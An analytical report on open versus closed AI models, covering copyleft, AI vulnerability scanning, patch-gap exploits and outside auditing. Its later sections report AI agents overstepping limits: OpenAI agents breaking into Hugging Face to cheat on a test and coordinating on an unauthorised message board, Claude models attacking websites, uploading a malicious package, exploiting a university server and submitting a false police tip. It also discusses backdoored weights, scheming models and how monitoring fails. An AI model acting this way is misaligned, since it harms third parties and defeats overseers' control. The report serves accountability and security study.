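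Free-software lawyers have encountered this gap before. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Richard Fontana, a co-author of one of the GNU licences, described it. A company can change a copyleft program and offer it as a service without publishing the changes, because it never gives anyone a copy. The Affero GPL, a stricter licence, is meant to prevent this by requiring the company to offer the modified source code to the service's users. Fontana thought it well-intended but not well-designed, and noted that businesses often use it to sell proprietary licences.

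He said AI had created more extreme imbalances of power than anything before it, but he doubted that another licence would correct them. A licence that forbids training would violate the standard definition of open source and might not work anyway. He proposed adding new freedoms to the old ones instead. Two of them apply directly to closed assistants: users should be able to verify that a service runs the software its operator claims, and they should have a realistic way to leave.

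### The chardet rewrite

Developers can also use AI to remove copyleft from a program without any help from the company that trained the model. Chardet is a small Python program that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets proprietary programs use chardet but requires changed versions of chardet itself to stay free. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for many years, rewrote it with a language model and released the result as version 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026, under a licence without copyleft.

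Blanchard did this against Pilgrim's wishes, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the long argument that followed. The new version has the same name and interface, so other programs can switch to it without changes. According to chardet's own changelog, this version correctly identified the encoding of 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points more than the previous version. Projects that forbid LGPL dependencies can now use it too.

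Copyright covers only a program's wording, so programmers who want to imitate a program safely often use a "clean room", where one group describes what the program does and another group, which has never seen the code, writes a new version. Blanchard knew the old code very well, and the model had probably trained on it. Even so, in a comment quoted by Willison, Fontana wrote that he saw no basis so far for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. Nobody had identified any protected part of the old code that survived in the new version.

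If that view holds, copyleft has lost a practical protection. Companies could always rewrite a copyleft program, but they usually found it cheaper to obey the licence than to pay programmers for months. A model makes the rewrite much cheaper. This would still be true if all models were open, since someone could do the rewrite with Kimi K3.

When models can rewrite programs with little labour, proprietary programs also become easier to replace. Free-software developers have been writing substitutes for them since GNU began, and a lack of labour has always held them back. But they usually have to work from how a proprietary program behaves, as Tridgell did with BitKeeper, whereas someone rewriting chardet can show the model its source code and tests. US copyright requires a human author, so a replacement that a model wrote almost alone may have no copyright, and a copyleft licence couldn't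 then stop a company from taking it.

### More users and fewer visitors

AI can also weaken free software by separating its authors from the people who use it. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI what program you want and letting it choose and combine the components. You may never learn which free packages it used, so you don't read their documentation, report faults or discover what their authors sell.

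In the model, developers put work into creating a package before they know how good it will be. They share it if the reward from its users outweighs the further work, τ, of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward includes money, reputation and job offers, and averages π per user. The number of packages that developers share is proportional to π/τ. AI encourages developers by making software more useful and easier to build on. But if a share v of all use goes through AI, and those users bring no reward, π falls to (1 − v) times its old value.

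Suppose 70% of use goes through AI. Koren and colleagues assume that at first only developers use it and the reward stays the same. With their preferred values, the formulas give about 16% more developers and 5% better packages. In the long run, the other users switch too. The cost of developing a package falls by 12%, but the reward per user falls by 70%. Developers share 70% fewer packages, and users end up roughly 36% worse off despite having better tools. The reward could fall by only about 11% before the number of developers dropped below its original level.

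Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue almost 80%. Lost visitors may not explain all of the fall in revenue, because Tailwind sells ready-made designs, and an AI that can produce a decent design competes with them directly. Koren and colleagues also cite evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, by about 25% within six months.

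The long-run result depends heavily on the assumption that AI users bring projects no reward. Many free-software projects don't rely on visitors for income. Large companies accounted for 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022, and many programmers publish a fix because they needed it themselves. Koren and colleagues find that a project could cope if about 84% of its income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts, but they think many projects are well short of that.

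An open-weight assistant would keep visitors away from Tailwind's documentation as much as a closed one would. Closed models might make one remedy easier. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay maintainers according to how often their assistants use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. A few large companies with detailed records could do this voluntarily or if a law required it. It would be hard to collect the money from thousands of people running Kimi K3 on their own servers.

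### Maintainers' time

Koren and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the cost of sharing a package, τ. But in their model, if AI cut that cost by 70%, developers would share as many packages as before even if the reward also fell by 70%. How much they share therefore depends heavily on whether AI saves maintainers time or wastes it.

AI has certainly wasted some of volunteers' time. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output. Volunteers spent hours checking flaws that didn't exist. Closing the best models didn't cause this, because anyone can produce a plausible false report with a cheap open model. The provider of a closed model can at least suspend an account used to produce thousands of them.

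AI also does useful work for maintainers, such as writing tests and fixing bugs. In experiments cited by Koren and colleagues, coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26 to 56%. In a study of 170,000 GitHub developers, AI use was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. These figures come from much weaker models than today's, and none measures the time maintainers spend reviewing other people's work. Denver Gingerich of the Software Freedom Conservancy suggested in April 2026 that the newcomers AI brings to free software may prove better than those in the last big influx.

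A maintainer can do much of this with an open-weight model. Keeping the best models closed matters more when the job needs one of them, as it may when an attacker is looking for the same flaws.

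## Who gets AI that finds software flaws, and what does that do to open code?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave about 200 organisations a model that was better at finding software flaws than anything available to the public. Anthropic and its partners have found flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them. Open projects face an added risk because they usually publish repairs before users can install them, and AI now helps attackers exploit the delay. One company responded by closing its source code, which removes some of the risk but also much outside help. Another used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help.

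### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read a stranger's files. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that only selected organisations could use it. A model that helps developers find and repair vulnerabilities can also help attackers find them. Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months, so it offered defenders a head start through its Project Glasswing programme.

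Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many free-software projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which it priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

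It also donated $4 million. According to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026), $2.5 million of this went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can pay for a lot of searching but not for people to check the results. The $4 million would employ 20 people for a year, assuming each costs $200,000.

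On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising such organisations is a sensible way to ration access, but it favours those whose importance is already obvious. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, which means Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

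Anthropic also said on 2 June that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 with filters on cybersecurity work. Since then it has mainly restricted what people may do with the model. OpenAI has a similar policy, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

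### Many flaws, few repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software, according to Anthropic's progress report from that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The report gave no total for how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed.

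Anthropic publishes more about the open-source projects it scans itself. The model first flags a possible flaw, which may not be real. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer, who has to write, test and release a fix. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

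| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of repairs by about three. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and decide that others aren't worth fixing. But more reports are coming. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those as real.

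A real flaw may still be minor. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings in Anthropic's public records after about five months of the programme. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Only a small share of the findings had both ratings, and Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic's own figures from May are similar. Of 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical, reviewers agreed that about 62% were that severe. So perhaps a little over half of the flaws the model rates as serious deserve that rating.

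Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Maintainers had fixed another 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, a drawback of letting findings wait in a queue.

How well a project copes with AI-found flaws depends largely on its staff. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of the 423. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that even a smaller batch from an earlier Claude model had required an emergency response from several engineering teams.

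Mozilla is nevertheless optimistic. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it argues that attackers have had the advantage because they can spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders must protect everything. But if a machine can cheaply find every flaw a person could, defenders can find them first. The argument is a good one for a project that has both the model and enough people to act on what it finds.

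Many volunteer projects have neither. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Rusackas reports in *Project Glasswing and the ASF* that some people in the Apache community welcomed the money, while others objected that unpaid maintainers would be left with a lot of work they hadn't asked for. AI may help with the repairs too, though somebody still has to review its patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

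Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, called the fuss over the restricted release of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). Mythos had produced five findings for curl: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability. Stenberg doesn't dismiss AI scanning in general. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the worthless reports of earlier years gave way to "high quality chaos" around March. In another AI scanning effort, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but so trivial that he was considering dropping out. Unlike a false report, which maintainers can discard, a correct one gives them something to fix.

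### Attackers read the repairs too

When an open project fixes a flaw, the change usually appears in its public source code first. The project then tests the change and releases a new version, which users install some time later. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, an attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what the change repaired and attack people who still have the old version.

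The gap can be especially long for a library, a component that other programs include. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The wolfSSL developers have fixed it, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adopts the fix and the owner installs the update.

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take scarce expertise, so few attackers could take advantage of the time between a fix's publication and its release to users. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, could write such exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model produced a working attack on each of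 the six Firefox releases they tried, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The $1,000 excludes most of the work. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox tests as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed at about the same total cost. Even so, the Firefox result shows that restricting Mythos doesn't protect users from this kind of attack, because anyone can already download a model that is good enough.

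Security researchers customarily give a developer up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. They assume that probably no one else has found the flaw. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this assumption no longer holds. Attackers can also act quickly once a flaw is public. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure.

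Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Suppose Mozilla publishes the code for a fix on the day of one release and ships it in the next, seven days later. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit then has five days to use it, plus however long users take to install the update.

Mozilla therefore keeps some information private for a while. It opens its reports on fixed security bugs only after most users have updated, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. It also holds back some of the tests that check a repair, because they can show how to trigger the flaw. An attacker may need two flaws in different layers to break out of Firefox's defences, so Mozilla plans to stagger some fixes to keep attackers from seeing both at once, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains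 correctifs en même temps*.

Ament and colleagues suggest that developers could keep the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship. The project would still be free software, since users would receive the source code with each release. But outsiders couldn't review a security fix before its release, so the project would depend more on a small trusted group. Large projects can form this group from their employees, but a project with one or two volunteers may have nobody else to check the work.

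### Cal.com closes its source

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its main code on 14 April 2026, a week after Glasswing began. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Pumfleet argued that attackers once needed years of experience and a lot of time but can now point an AI at an open codebase, and that publishing the code had become like handing out "the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com still offers an open version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under the permissive MIT licence. The company's production code had already diverged from that version and included rewritten systems for logging in and handling data.

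FOSS Force dismissed the move as "security through obscurity". This objection goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system. By the same reasoning, Cal.com should expect its code to leak one day and make sure the software would still be secure.

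Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers not to depend on secrecy, but publishing code can still do harm. A large web service contains mistakes, and hiding its code may delay attackers while the company finds and fixes those mistakes.

AI can also analyse programs without their source code. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on security patches for Firefox, whose source is public, and for the core of Windows, whose source isn't. The model produced working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches (44%) and eight of 21 Windows patches (38%). The programs and attacks differed, so the small gap between those rates means little, but the model could write exploits for Windows even though its source is closed.

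This argument is weaker against Cal.com than against Microsoft, because closing the source hides more of a hosted service than of a program that people install. Anyone who owns a copy of Windows can analyse its machine instructions. A hosted service like Cal.com's runs mostly on the company's own servers, where an attacker can only send requests and study the responses.

Cal.com also gives up help from outside. In January 2026, according to WhyOps, Gecko Security published serious flaws that an AI tool had found in Cal.com's hosted service, including one that allowed complete account takeover. That supports Pumfleet's claim about what AI can find, but it also shows outsiders using AI to tell the company about its mistakes. Pumfleet complained that every AI scanner finds different flaws, but that is a reason to want more people scanning. If each scanner independently found half of the flaws,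 four together would find about 94%. Real scanners' findings probably overlap more, so the gain would be smaller.

Reports from outsiders are less useful if nobody has time to act on them. Anthropic said in May that users of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. But Mozilla's paid engineers fixed hundreds in a month in public code, so having staff probably matters more than keeping the code closed.

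Cal.com's decision is defensible for a hosted service with enough engineers to replace the outside help. It would make much less sense for a library like wolfSSL, because attackers could still analyse the compiled copies, while the people who depend on the library could no longer repair it themselves. Cal.com doesn't seem to have prompted a rush of other projects to close their source. Mike McQuaid, who leads the Homebrew project, said in ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* that people overstate how many projects are doing so or winding down.

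### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later said its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The models had gained access to the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it when OpenAI got in touch.

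Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were involved, says that investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions had failed, so the investigators had to pick out the few that mattered.

Hugging Face first tried closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands from the log. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company.

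Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

Approved access might have solved part of the problem. Anthropic's verification programme lifts some safeguards for security professionals, but a company would need approval before an emergency and would still have to send its logs to Anthropic. Running a model locally avoids both difficulties, but few free-software projects can match Hugging Face's computing power and expertise. Hugging Face was also using GLM-5.2 to read evidence, whereas a maintainer who wants to find the subtlest flaws in well-tested software may still need a model like Mythos.

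Attackers have the same freedom that helped Hugging Face. In June a security company was recommending GLM-5.2 to defenders while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could bypass its limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Z.ai did give defenders some notice before it released GLM-5.3's weights in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that by then Z.ai had launched a site for disclosing flaws and said its models had found more than 2,400. Glasswing's first partners had already been using Mythos Preview for about four months when GLM-5.3 was released. Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, about as long as it takes on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

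## Can outsiders hold secret AI development to account?

Outsiders can hold AI companies to account for some of what they do in secret, but usually only after a company gives them access or reports its own mistakes. Anyone can closely examine an open-weight model without permission. However, the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and nothing about what the developer does with unreleased models. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of this, but regulators still rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

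### What an auditor can see

An auditor here is an outsider who tests an AI system for faults and risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Run tests and search for harmful answers |
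| Grey-box | Some inner information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune | Study how the model works and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its cause and judge the company's decisions |

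"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor can find faults but can't prove that there are none. The outputs also come from the whole service, so a harmless answer may mean that the model is safe or that a separate filter caught a dangerous answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

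Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers. Even if the answers match, the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics at all, which is much stronger evidence that it won't change its answers to suit them.

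Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo most of that training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it would do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works the same way for every model, carries less risk than deeper access and gives evidence about how the actual system behaves. They don't settle when an auditor needs more access. A regulator can learn a lot from a hiring tool's outputs about whether it rejects more women than men, but can't rely on outputs to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability that normally stays hidden.

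### How access has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, there were no publicly known outside audits of a leading closed model that used more than black-box access and a few documents. According to Anthropic, it and OpenAI went somewhat further in 2025, when they tested each other's models with some of the filters relaxed. This was still black-box testing, but relaxing the filters made it easier to distinguish the models' own behaviour from the filters' effects.

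In early 2026 the research group METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information. According to PulseAugur's summary of the results, *METR*, the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission but couldn't have withstood serious efforts to stop them.

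METR got a closer look after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigators found about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

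Black-box testing could not have uncovered that, because the investigators needed records of what had happened inside the company. But they worked on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice because the data had gaps. It could also redact the report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

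METR has since asked that investigators also be able to search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors also have access to meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing power. Meeting notes could show whether managers knew about a fault before they released a model, which the weights can't show.

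Since Casper and colleagues wrote, investigators have also been able to use a model's written reasoning as evidence. It is much easier to read than a list of weights, and it may reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model's stated reasons often differ from the process that produced its answer. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning can't make even this limited check.

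Companies reasonably worry that an auditor with deeper access could leak valuable secrets, though they already take a similar risk with their staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Casper and colleagues suggest running an auditor's analyses on the company's own servers, so that the weights never leave them. Auditors could also work on site, as more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries do at nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. METR's visit showed that on-site access is practical, at least for a few trusted people over a few days.

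### What open weights reveal

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access to that model without asking for it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say outsiders can use this access to study the model's internal mechanisms, look for hidden biases, repeat one another's tests and compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, co-wrote the framework and so has an interest in promoting these benefits. But the benefits are real; a researcher can, for instance, rerun a test on the same weights five years later.

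A model's weights don't come with a list of its training data. A researcher can test whether a model reproduces a particular novel, but failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the novel wasn't in the training data. Outsiders have found much more when the data was public. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who discovered hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets.

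Open weights also do little to help outsiders learn how a model affects the people who use it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They argue this is partly because only companies have the records of users' conversations, incident reports and internal test results. The developer of an open-weight model may not have these records either, because other people run the copies.

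Scientists rely heavily on open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) analysed 21 million scientific articles published up to June 2026. Among the 2026 articles that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models, while use of Meta's Llama and Mistral's models fell. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China used Chinese open-weight models and 18.5% used other open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, about a third of the open-weight use in those papers would need a replacement.

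These figures cover all of science, where a typical researcher might use a model to sort survey answers, so they don't show how much safety research depends on open weights. But safety research on a model's internal mechanisms must depend on them almost entirely, because people outside the companies can't do it unless they have the model's weights or the developer arranges access.

Researchers can also learn about closed models by studying open ones. Baack argues in *What should open source AI aspire to be?* that the two have similar designs and ways of preparing data, so an open model can serve as a stand-in for a closed one. Some of the best evidence for this comes from attacks. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, to which they had full access, and then tried them on the closed ones.

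An open model becomes a less reliable stand-in for a closed one as companies keep more of how they build their models secret. Researchers can use the open model to show that a fault is possible, but they still have to test the closed model to see whether it shares the fault. When the fault concerns training data, such as a collection of private medical records, researchers can't learn from an open model what another company collected.

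### Does anyone look?

Free-software developers often argue that public code is safer because many people can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond made the idea famous in the 1990s with the line "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Two well-known failures show how much this depends on enough people actually inspecting the code.

The first, Heartbleed, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still working by sending a short message, along with its length, for the server to repeat. The server didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000 characters long and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flawed code was public for about two years before researchers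 at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. Huge companies depended on OpenSSL, but it had only one full-time developer.

The other involved XZ Utils, a small compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer and then added a back door to versions released in early 2024. The back door would have let its creator run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in took half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ before most systems had installed the affected versions.

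The discovery of the XZ back door was partly a success for openness, because Freund didn't need anyone's permission to investigate and could show others what he found. But it was luck that someone so persistent noticed a half-second delay. Reviewers had missed the back door because its author hid much of it in compressed test files, which were public but couldn't be read as code.

A model's weights are like those test files, only much larger. Somebody could train a model to write secure code except when it sees a certain phrase, and then publish the weights. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests are unreliable at finding such back doors. White-box methods offer a better chance, but nobody can yet thoroughly explain a large model's calculations. AI has recently made it much easier to find flaws in source code, and it may eventually do the same for weights. For now, many people test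 models with open weights, but very few can claim to understand the weights themselves.

### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment is the hardest thing for outsiders to check, because there may be no product to test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced models internally first, because the models can do AI research there, which is the scarcest and most valuable work. Some models might never have outside users.

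They focus on two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If that model helped train its successor or did some of the company's safety research, it could pass on its goals or weaken the methods meant to detect them. The other is that a company whose AI keeps speeding up its own research could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders understood what was happening.

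Both scenarios were speculative in 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little the public knew about what companies were doing. The Hugging Face break-in has made the general worry more concrete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in was mainly the work of a research model that only OpenAI used. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from secretly shaping a successor or accumulating political power.

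Outsiders can learn about a released model from users' complaints and researchers' tests, but they have almost no such evidence about a model used only inside a company, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the public one. Companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions internally, which are trained to comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs. A company can also add new tools or fine-tune the model every few days without announcing a new version.

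Publishing the weights of released models wouldn't let outsiders hold secret development to account. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which employees can use them, and give selected government agencies a written account of each model's abilities and safeguards. In return, the agencies might help the companies with energy and security. The public would still depend on the agencies to ask good questions.

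### What companies disclosed in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. It found the same day that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them, and it stopped the tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, so even the company had missed them for about three months, and no outsider could have searched the 481 million transcripts it scanned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

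Anthropic was also slow to discover a much smaller incident. On 18 July, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

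According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police then found the tip in their own records. They had the evidence all along, but nothing in the anonymous tip showed that an AI had written it.

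Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic didn't know about the incidents, so a rule requiring prompt reporting wouldn't have prevented it. Companies would also have to look for such incidents. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

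Anthropic's account also described other cases, including one in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Anthropic said the practical effects of all these cases were minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it kept most of the affected organisations' names private, partly at their request. It still deserves some credit for looking for such cases. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never searches, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to which company is safest.

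### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor would never think to ask about, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had co-written Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

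In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers said they worried that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

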